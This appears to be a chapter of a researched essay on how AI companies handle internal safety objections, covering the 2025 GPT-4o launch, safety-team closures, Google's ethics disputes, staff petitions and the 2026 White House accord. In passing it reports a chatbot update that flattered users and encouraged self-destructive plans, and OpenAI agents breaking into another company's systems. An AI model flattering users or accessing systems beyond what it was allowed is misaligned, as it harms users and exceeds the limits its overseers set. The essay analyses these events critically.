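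An objection could also delay a release without vetoing it. If two testers are uneasy, for example, the company could wait a few days while a colleague tries to work out what is bothering them. In April 2025, someone could have asked the old and new models questions in which the user was plainly mistaken and compared their answers. A short delay would have done little harm, because the previous version was good enough for OpenAI to go back to it.

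The launch is easy to judge too harshly in hindsight, since the public knows about these testers' unease only because the update went wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say in its account how often testers had felt that one was slightly off. If they felt this every time, their unease was not evidence of a problem with the April update in particular, and a sensible manager might have discounted it. The missing test is harder to excuse, because staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, and OpenAI explicitly discouraged it in the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave. Thompson holds executives responsible for mistakes of a kind they should have expected, which seems a fairer criticism of the missing test than of the decision to launch.

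OpenAI has since adopted a rule for alarms that indicate a likely breach of a critical security boundary. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the safety, security and research teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Teams that remain unsure should therefore stop, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI launched the update despite uncertainty. OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running it, and said that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

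The 30-minute rule works because the company can define a security boundary beforehand. It would be much harder to write a similar rule for a model that feels wrong to an experienced tester. A rule based on the number of objections, or on who makes them, avoids that difficulty because nobody has to describe the fault first.

### Release reviews in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company now reviews its most advanced models. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model passes through three stages, and a safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before each move to wider use.

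1. In research, staff train and test the model in an isolated environment.
2. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily staff can monitor it. Some of these tests replay records of earlier programming work to see how the model tends to act.
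3. In external deployment, the public can use it. OpenAI first runs more safety tests and looks back at the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test the most capable models.

OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and the board's committee oversees the process. In 2025, leadership could reject the group's recommendations. If it still can, the group's role is only advisory.

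Using a model at work before releasing it gives more people time to notice faults that the tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from that year, in which staff making limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. OpenAI responded much better here than it had to the GPT-4o testers, though this time it could work from observed failures rather than a general unease.

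OpenAI also wants to base its decisions on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured arguments, able to withstand criticism, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In April 2025, the testers had to give a convincing reason to stop the launch. A safety case would have required the people who wanted to launch to show convincingly that the model was safe. If OpenAI had required evidence that the update would not encourage self-destructive plans, someone might have noticed that the company had no test for sycophancy.

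That would have helped only if the person writing the case had thought of the danger, or a colleague reviewing it had pointed out the omission. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because AI models become complex in new ways as they get more capable. Its September 2026 guidelines concern the training of frontier models, so a modest change to a chatbot's personality might not get the same scrutiny, though the April update shows that such a change can do harm.

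### A debate about calling the police

Two months after the GPT-4o update, about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police about a ChatGPT user in Canada. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days in June 2025, and an automated system had flagged the conversations to staff. The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

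On 10 February 2026 the user, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five children and a teacher at a school, according to the German broadcaster DW. She also killed herself. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Canadian police after the attack and confirmed that it had considered alerting them earlier.

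OpenAI said the conversations had not met its threshold for a report to the police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Accounts differ on who applied that threshold. The Decoder attributes the decision to management, while Fortune (2026) reports that the dozen employees debated whether to make a report and decided against it. The case resembles the GPT-4o launch if managers overruled staff who wanted to call the police, but if the staff made the decision themselves, they may simply have followed the company's rule.

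This case concerned a product already in use, and the staff were judging a user's conduct instead of a colleague's work. A false alarm would also have affected people outside the company. Police might have questioned someone who was writing fiction, and users might have become afraid to discuss violent thoughts. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so if one in a million wrote something equally alarming, staff would face 500 cases a week. Nearly all of those users would never attack anyone, and the staff in June 2025 couldn't know that this user would.

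Still, the threshold may have been too high. Requiring imminent danger excludes a person who is seriously planning an attack but has not chosen a date. The company had no rule for when to act on the GPT-4o testers' doubts, whereas in the Tumbler Ridge case it had a rule that gave it a reason not to act. Companies therefore need to check their thresholds against past cases, including those in which they did nothing.

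In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the failure to alert the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the company said the same month that it had strengthened its safeguards and that it notifies police when conversations suggest "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". This wording is nearly the same as the 2025 threshold, although staff may now apply it less strictly. The lawsuits in the title, reported in September, accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of safety.

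OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and, when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, will be more careful with information that could be misused. OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, so the number doesn't show whether it has become more willing to refer users. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To show whether the referral threshold has improved, that report would need to cover the cases OpenAI considered but did not refer, as well as those it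 did.

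## Specialist ethics and safety teams, from Google in 2020 to OpenAI in 2026

A company can put the specialists who look for dangers its ordinary tests miss in a separate team, or spread them among its product teams and tell everyone that safety is part of the job. Since 2020, several large AI companies have built separate teams and later broken them up, often saying that the specialists would have more influence closer to the work.

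The best-known case is probably Google's Ethical AI team, led by the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. In January 2020 they and several colleagues published a detailed method for auditing a company's AI products from the inside. By February 2021 both of them no longer worked at Google.

### An audit from inside the company

Outside auditors usually examine a product after its release, when it may already have hurt someone, and often they can only send it inputs and see its outputs. Employees can see the training data and talk to the engineers before the launch. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit designed around that access. The audit is meant to be separate from ordinary quality testing, because a product can work reliably and still do harm, as a power plant can run perfectly while polluting a river.

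The paper describes a five-stage audit and illustrates it with an invented company and two invented clients. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

1. **Scoping.** The auditors ask what the product is for and who might be hurt, and hardly touch the product itself. They write an ethical review, with help from independent experts and people from marginalised groups, and an assessment of the product's social effects.
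2. **Mapping.** They record who built which part, interview those people, and begin a list of the ways the product could fail. The booth may never photograph people who don't smile in the expected way, including some autistic people.
3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the documents exist. These include a datasheet, which explains how the engineers got their data, and a model card, which describes what the model is for and how well it works for different groups. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write it. The booth's datasheet reveals that more than three-quarters of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under.
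4. **Testing.** They try to make the product fail in the ways they have listed, then rate each risk as high, medium or low according to how likely and how serious it is.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. They also file all the documents together, as makers of medical devices must, so that someone can later reconstruct the decisions.

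The company could approve the photo booth after retraining the model on more varied faces and making the smile trigger opt-in. It might delay or cancel the child-abuse screening tool, since a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could break up a family.

An audit like this would have had a good chance of saving the man with chest pain in the chatbot example. Raji and colleagues warn that decisions can each be correct in their own context but harmful in combination, so their auditors talk to people across the whole project. They would have found the filter on short calls in the datasheet and learned from the testing staff that the test data came from the same filtered set.

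The method doesn't settle what happens when the auditors and the company disagree. The auditors' report informs the decision to launch or abandon a product, but leaders make it. The method also sets no standard for how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Raji and colleagues leave open how a company should choose which products to audit, and acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit. Because both clients are invented, the paper contains no evidence about how a real product team would respond to bad news.

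### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

Later in 2020, Gebru and Mitchell worked on a paper with the linguist Emily Bender and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) warns about the race to build ever larger language models. These models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudice from text scraped from the internet, and produce fluent sentences that readers may trust too much. The subject was sensitive for Google, which already used a language model in its search engine.

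Google requires its researchers to get internal approval before submitting a paper. In November, managers told Gebru to withdraw this one or remove the Google employees' names from it. By her account, they would not at first tell her who had objected or give her the objections in writing. She replied that she would remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including explaining who had made the decision and why. Otherwise, she said, she would arrange a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's diversity efforts and its treatment of her. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect.

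Gebru says that she had offered to discuss leaving but had not resigned, and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had set conditions the company could not meet and that it respected her decision to leave. He also said that the paper had reached reviewers one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of her team answered that researchers routinely broke the two-week rule and that a manager had approved the paper. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter of protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, but he did not apologise for the decision.

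Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Journalists reported that she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing, and called her own dismissal devastating.

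Nobody outside Google can judge the charge against Mitchell without seeing what she copied. The two accounts of Gebru's departure differ on whether she resigned, but in both, managers blocked a paper by the company's own ethics specialists and Gebru asked who was behind the decision. Dean's criticism of the paper's references may have been fair, but authors normally just add missing references. The team's separation from the groups that built Google's products did not protect it from executives who were responsible for both.

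### Closures and mergers, 2023 to 2026

Other companies later dismantled their teams more quietly.

| Date | Team | What happened to the staff | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Microsoft laid off the few who were left | Company-wide job cuts; others would continue the work |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Most moved to generative AI products | To bring them closer to product development |
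| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | Both leaders resigned; others joined wider research | To integrate the work across research |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | OpenAI spread them among other teams | The leader resigned to work more independently |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | OpenAI moved all seven to other teams | The leader said the research was wrapping up |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, safety teams | They now report to a head of research and safety | To give safety an earlier role in decisions |

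Microsoft's team had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere and left about seven, and the company cut those jobs the following March. It kept a central Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people doing such work in its product groups. Former members of the team said that the central office wrote principles that designers often didn't know how to apply, and that the team's job had been to show designers how.

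In 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said when he left that it had struggled to get enough computing power for its research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything a person can, and that only about 16 remained by August. He described the decline as "people sort of individually giving up". These figures are one critic's count, made after he had left, but individual departures can weaken a team as much as a formal closure.

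Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, wanted more independence and freedom to publish, according to Business Insider. Gebru had wanted something similar at Google. Brundage's staff moved to other teams, according to Fortune (2024).

The end of Mission Alignment is weaker evidence that OpenAI was neglecting safety. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes the team's purpose as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is a different job from controlling a dangerous model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, however, calls the team Superalignment's successor. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". He told Platformer that the team's research was ending, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*, and he left the company that summer.

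In July 2026, OpenAI made a change that affected many more people. It placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job expanded from research and alignment to research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, left after the change, and Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese. In a memo quoted by WIRED, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter. He said safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

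Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) adds that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July, and that the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. Senior people from sales and operations also left, so the departures don't show that OpenAI singled out safety, but the company still lost a lot of experience in a short time.

### Did OpenAI close its Preparedness team?

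OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether another closure happened. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that OpenAI set up a dedicated Preparedness team in December 2023 to assess catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and quoted OpenAI's reply, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

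The two sides seem to agree on the arrangement but disagree over whether it still counts as a team. The arrangement was not entirely new. In 2025, after an earlier change of leadership, a spokesperson had described preparedness work as spread across several teams. OpenAI then hired Dylan Scandinaro from its competitor Anthropic in February 2026 to run that work, and about five months later he moved to a narrower job on self-improving AI.

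About a week after the reported closure, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached the "critical" level. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, a model at that level needs safeguards during development, even if the company has no plan to release it. The slowdown is the best evidence that specialists inside other teams can still get a model held back. But The Next Web points out that OpenAI hasn't said who made the decision, so the new arrangement may have had little to do with it. OpenAI was also applying an existing threshold, and it is less clear who will now notice when a threshold is missing.

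### Separate teams against embedded staff

Chen's argument for embedding safety staff resembles Meta's and has some merit. Ali and colleagues' interviewees described product teams that asked for ethical advice only after they had trained a model. A specialist who sits with the engineers hears about a new data filter on the day someone adds it. People can also send warnings to a central team and then forget them.

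Critics answer that when work is assigned to everyone, soon nobody takes responsibility for it. Platformer's 2024 column *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, loses enthusiasm, gradually cuts their funding, and dissolves the team in a reorganisation when some of them speak out. It then announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. Diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to feel less responsible for a task when others share it, gives some reason to expect trouble from this change.

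This criticism applies to some reorganisations more than others. OpenAI says it has a named leader for each kind of catastrophic risk, which assigns responsibility more clearly than telling thousands of engineers to care about safety. But dividing the work by subject can miss dangers that span subjects. A model might be slightly below the danger level in both biology and hacking, yet be able to break into a laboratory's computers and use what it found there. Each specialist could truthfully report that the model had passed. Someone has to review the two results together, just as someone needed to test the combined GPT-4o update for flattery.

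Embedded staff therefore tend to know more about each product, and a central team is better placed to see risks that cut across several.

A central team is also more independent, because its members don't need a product manager's approval for their promotions. That independence has limits. The Google dispute was with executives above the product teams, and specialists anywhere in a company still answer to its chief executive. At OpenAI, merging the jobs of research head and safety head removes a useful check. If two people held those jobs and disagreed about a launch, they would have to take the question to someone above them, and others would hear about it. Glaese, who led alignment work before the merger, may well settle such questions carefully, but she can now do so alone, and fewer people will know about them.

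Neither design gives anyone the authority to stop a launch. The auditors in Raji and colleagues' method work in a dedicated team and can only advise. Meta's Responsible AI team reportedly had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could carry out its own projects. An embedded specialist might have influence if she attends the meeting where managers set the launch date, unless they invite her only as a courtesy. According to The Next Web, critics of the OpenAI merger think a safety team inside research is less able to delay or block a product than one that reports separately. That seems likely, but a written right to veto launches would help either kind of team more than a change in whom it reports to.

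A separate team has a visible budget and headcount, so people notice when a company cuts them, but this separation also makes the team easy to close. Superalignment's 20 per cent was an unusually clear promise, and Leike could complain publicly that his team had not received enough. If a company instead asks its engineers to spend some of their time on safety, a busy product manager can reduce that time to almost nothing without an announcement.

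Companies can combine the two designs, because where safety staff work and who controls their careers are separate decisions. Safety staff could work alongside the engineers every day while a central safety office hires them, sets their pay and hears their objections. Financial auditing has a similar arrangement. Raji and colleagues note that internal auditors in finance can usually see any records and question anyone they need to, while the head of internal audit decides how much evidence they need. Nobody seems to have compared such an arrangement with the alternatives at AI companies, so the case for it is based on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

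It would also need time in the schedule. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company in the autumn of 2026 and published an essay about it on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks the problem is the culture rather than a missing rule, because the company's sprint from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's is only one view, but he was unusually well placed to form it. If he is right, which team the safety staff belong to matters less than whether the company can delay a launch until they finish their work.

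### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes having an internal safety team. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the agreement. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards among the commitments.

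The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI, its AI business, on the list. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out what each company agreed to do.

By 31 December 2026:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.

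By 31 January 2027:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

As of 6 December 2026, none of these deadlines had passed. The commitments were still voluntary, and the auditors had no set date to finish. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

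A company could meet the first of these commitments fairly easily. None of the five requires the internal team to have a minimum size, its own budget or the power to delay a release, so OpenAI might meet the first with the staff it already has under Jain. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible priority after a year in which OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems, but a team with only that task would not have caught the faults that Google's specialists looked for, such as a product that works badly for some groups of people.

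The external auditors could be more independent than any internal team, though each company will choose and presumably pay its own. How much they find will depend on their access. If a company lets them test its models but not interview its engineers, they will have the limited view that Raji and colleagues wanted internal audits to overcome. If they can read training records and talk to safety staff in private, those staff could also bring them concerns that managers have dismissed.

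## Staff acting together: Project Maven, OpenAI's board crisis and the 2026 petition

An employee who can't delay a launch alone may be able to do it with enough colleagues. A company can easily ignore or fire one engineer, but it can't quickly replace a large part of its workforce. A large group also protects its members. Suppose a company would fire ten people, chosen at random, for signing a protest letter. Each signer would have a 50 per cent chance of losing their job if 20 people signed, but a one in 400 chance if 4,000 did. A real company would probably single out the organisers, so they would get the least protection.

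### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on it. Google employees had leaked the information to journalists, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, and they wrote an open letter after the story was published.

Google employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Project Maven and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed. Fortune (2018) repeated a Gizmodo report that about a dozen had resigned.

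Software Ethics Casebook's *April 2018 Open Letter* quotes the signers' view that "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". They rejected the idea that only the Pentagon would be responsible for how it used Google's software. In Mohsen and Naumov's model, no single signer would be responsible for Maven, because none could have guaranteed its end. But 4,000 people together had a good chance of ending Google's part in it. The duty to prevent harm when doing so requires little sacrifice therefore seems to cover signing a letter as well as reporting a defect, at least when the letter is likely to work.

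*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes the staff's influence to bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can make the other lose by refusing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses. AI specialists were scarce, with estimates of the world's supply ranging from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16 per cent of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers. Google also depends on the public's goodwill more than a company that sells mainly to governments does.

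The signers warned that military work could "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", according to Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. On 1 June, Google's leaders told staff that the company would not seek to renew the Project Maven contract when it expired in 2019. A week later, Google published AI principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. *An open letter to tell Google* (Casilli, 2018) notes that the company still intended to work with the military.

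The employees therefore got much of what they wanted, though Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and its pledge was narrower than the policy they had asked for. This is a better result than Widder and colleagues' study would suggest when employees object to a company's goals. Giving way was probably easier for Google because it could drop Maven without changing its main business.

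The victory didn't give staff a regular say in such decisions. In August 2018 they learned about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and had to write another letter. In an email that Belfield quotes, two employees complained that protesting against one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

Google's pledge also depended on the company's willingness to keep it. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. In April 2026 more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. They argued mainly that Google can't monitor how the military uses its models on classified networks cut off from the internet, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Google went ahead and agreed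 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for "any lawful purpose".

For *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) asked current and former staff why the second protest had failed. A woman who had resigned over Maven said layoffs had weakened employees' position. She also said Google had learned from 2018 and made it harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said many colleagues didn't know about the contract because managers had never clearly told them.

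OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had by then accepted similar terms, so employees who left Google in protest had fewer places to go. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon then ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google's managers could cite that order as a risk of giving in to their staff.

Some of the difference may be because fewer people objected. The 2026 letter reached about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the number in 2018, and some employees presumably think that AI companies should help their country's armed forces. Nobody can tell from the signatures how many employees stayed silent because they agreed with the contract, hadn't heard of it, or were afraid for their jobs.

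### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI employees acting together reversed the dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, which their own colleagues had helped bring about. Unusually, the board of a non-profit controlled the company, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, sat on that board. He later testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

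Sutskever had given more detail in a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written the board's independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of the evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He didn't show Altman the memo, and he admitted he hadn't checked some of Murati's claims with the people involved.

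This was peer oversight of the chief executive, in which colleagues took their evidence to the board, the only body that could act on it. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples.

Staff demanded Altman's return almost at once. By Monday, about 700 of some 770 employees had signed a letter saying that they might join him at Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The count soon passed 730, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Murati and Sutskever both signed. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Sutskever and two other directors who had voted against him left the board.

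OpenAI's employees had exceptional bargaining power. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, so they risked little by leaving, and OpenAI could not have survived without them. It is less clear why so many signed the letter threatening to leave.

Loyalty alone would not usually unite nine-tenths of a workforce, though it is the simplest explanation, since Altman had led the company to enormous success and many employees admired him. Loyalty also hardly explains why Sutskever signed, as he had spent a year considering whether Altman should go. At a trial in May 2026, Sutskever stood by his part in the dismissal but also said "I didn't want it to be destroyed", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Someone could want a different chief executive and still sign to keep the company together.

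Distrust of the decision probably mattered more. The signers' first complaint was about how the board had removed the two men. They knew the directors had dismissed a successful leader without warning, and they had seen no evidence against him. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair for OpenAI's new board, later found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving him a chance to respond. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal. Given what they knew at the time, employees had reason to doubt the board even if its concerns were justified.

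They also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the company fell apart, those shares might be worth very little, so even employees with no strong opinion of Altman had a financial reason to want him back. Moving to Microsoft might also have made the shares worthless, so the threat to leave was most useful to employees if they never had to carry it out. Business Insider reported a few weeks later that many of them had not wanted to work for Microsoft.

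Some employees also felt pressure from their colleagues to sign, according to the same report. Everyone could see the names, so as the list grew, it became easier to notice who was missing. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of the 770 employees sign immediately, 250 will sign once they see 100 names, another 350 will sign once they see 350, and 70 will never sign. The letter ends up with 700 names. If only 90 people had signed at first, the 250 would have kept waiting and the letter would have stopped at 90, even though the strength of feeling in the company was almost the same.

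Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's Superalignment team, was among those who refused to sign. OpenAI fired him in 2024. Mowshowitz summarises his account in *OpenAI #8* and warns that it gives only his side. Aschenbrenner mentions his refusal to sign, but also a memo he had written criticising the company's security, so his case is weak evidence that OpenAI punished people for not signing.

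Nobody seems to have surveyed the signers, so any ranking of these motives is partly guesswork. Distrust of the board and fear for the company's value seem to best explain the size of the majority, because they would move people who didn't care much about Altman. Peer pressure would then explain some of the later signatures.

Whatever their motives, the employees defeated the one body that could overrule their chief executive. They may have been right to want him back, but they chose without seeing the evidence that two of their most senior colleagues had collected. A future board would have to consider whether staff would accept a dismissal, which weakens its power to dismiss in practice. The old board could have reduced the risk that staff would reject its decision by telling them more. It could not have published the whole memo without exposing Murati, but it could have described the kinds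 of incident that worried it and said that an independent investigator would examine them.

### Pacing the Frontier

The next big joint action was a petition to the US government. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, staff from several competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", meaning ways to slow all the leading developers together.

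*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers and said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the petition's first evening. It compares the number of signatories from each company with the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn.

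| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind and other Google signers | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's total later reached 394, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company fired in October 2026. That is still less than 4 per cent of its staff, whereas about 90 per cent signed the letter about Altman. But by 2026 the company had more than ten times as many staff, many in jobs far from research, and the 2023 crisis had threatened everyone's income within days. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's employees care more about their chief executive than about safety.

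The employers' responses were mostly friendly. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said the world might at some point need to "pace the rate of AI advancement", and that it hoped to help develop the means to do so. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* notes that Altman did not sign, but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta was divided, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising control were themselves more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

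The support made signing fairly safe for most people, except perhaps at Meta. It also made the petition hardly a check on the companies. Google's employees had asked their own managers to give up a contract, whereas the 2026 signers asked their employers for nothing, and one employer had helped write the text. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added that he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. If the petition had included that request, employees could have held their own companies to it.

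Other critics thought the wording was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the text was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz largely agreed about the danger but defended the wording because people could sign the text without sharing any particular view of the risks. A stronger text would presumably have had fewer signers, especially among executives.

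The signers' influence came mainly from their expertise, since they didn't threaten to leave. Belfield calls a network of experts who share beliefs about their field and a policy aim an "epistemic community". One example is the nuclear strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting anti-missile defences. Such a group has more influence when its members are united, the issue is uncertain, and policymakers trust them. Here, the companies' support may have reduced that trust. According to Huxiu, some critics suspected that leading companies were trying to change the rules through regulation because they were falling behind.

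The petition's effect is unclear. The White House accord followed two months later, but none of its dated commitments provides a way to slow the whole industry.

### Why one company's staff can't slow the industry

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best for itself by acting in a way that leaves both worse off. The invented scores below show how good each combination of the two companies' choices is for one of them.

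| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

The company scores one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. If employees force only their own company to slow down, its score drops to 0 and the rival keeps racing. Project Maven followed this pattern on a small scale when Google left and the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

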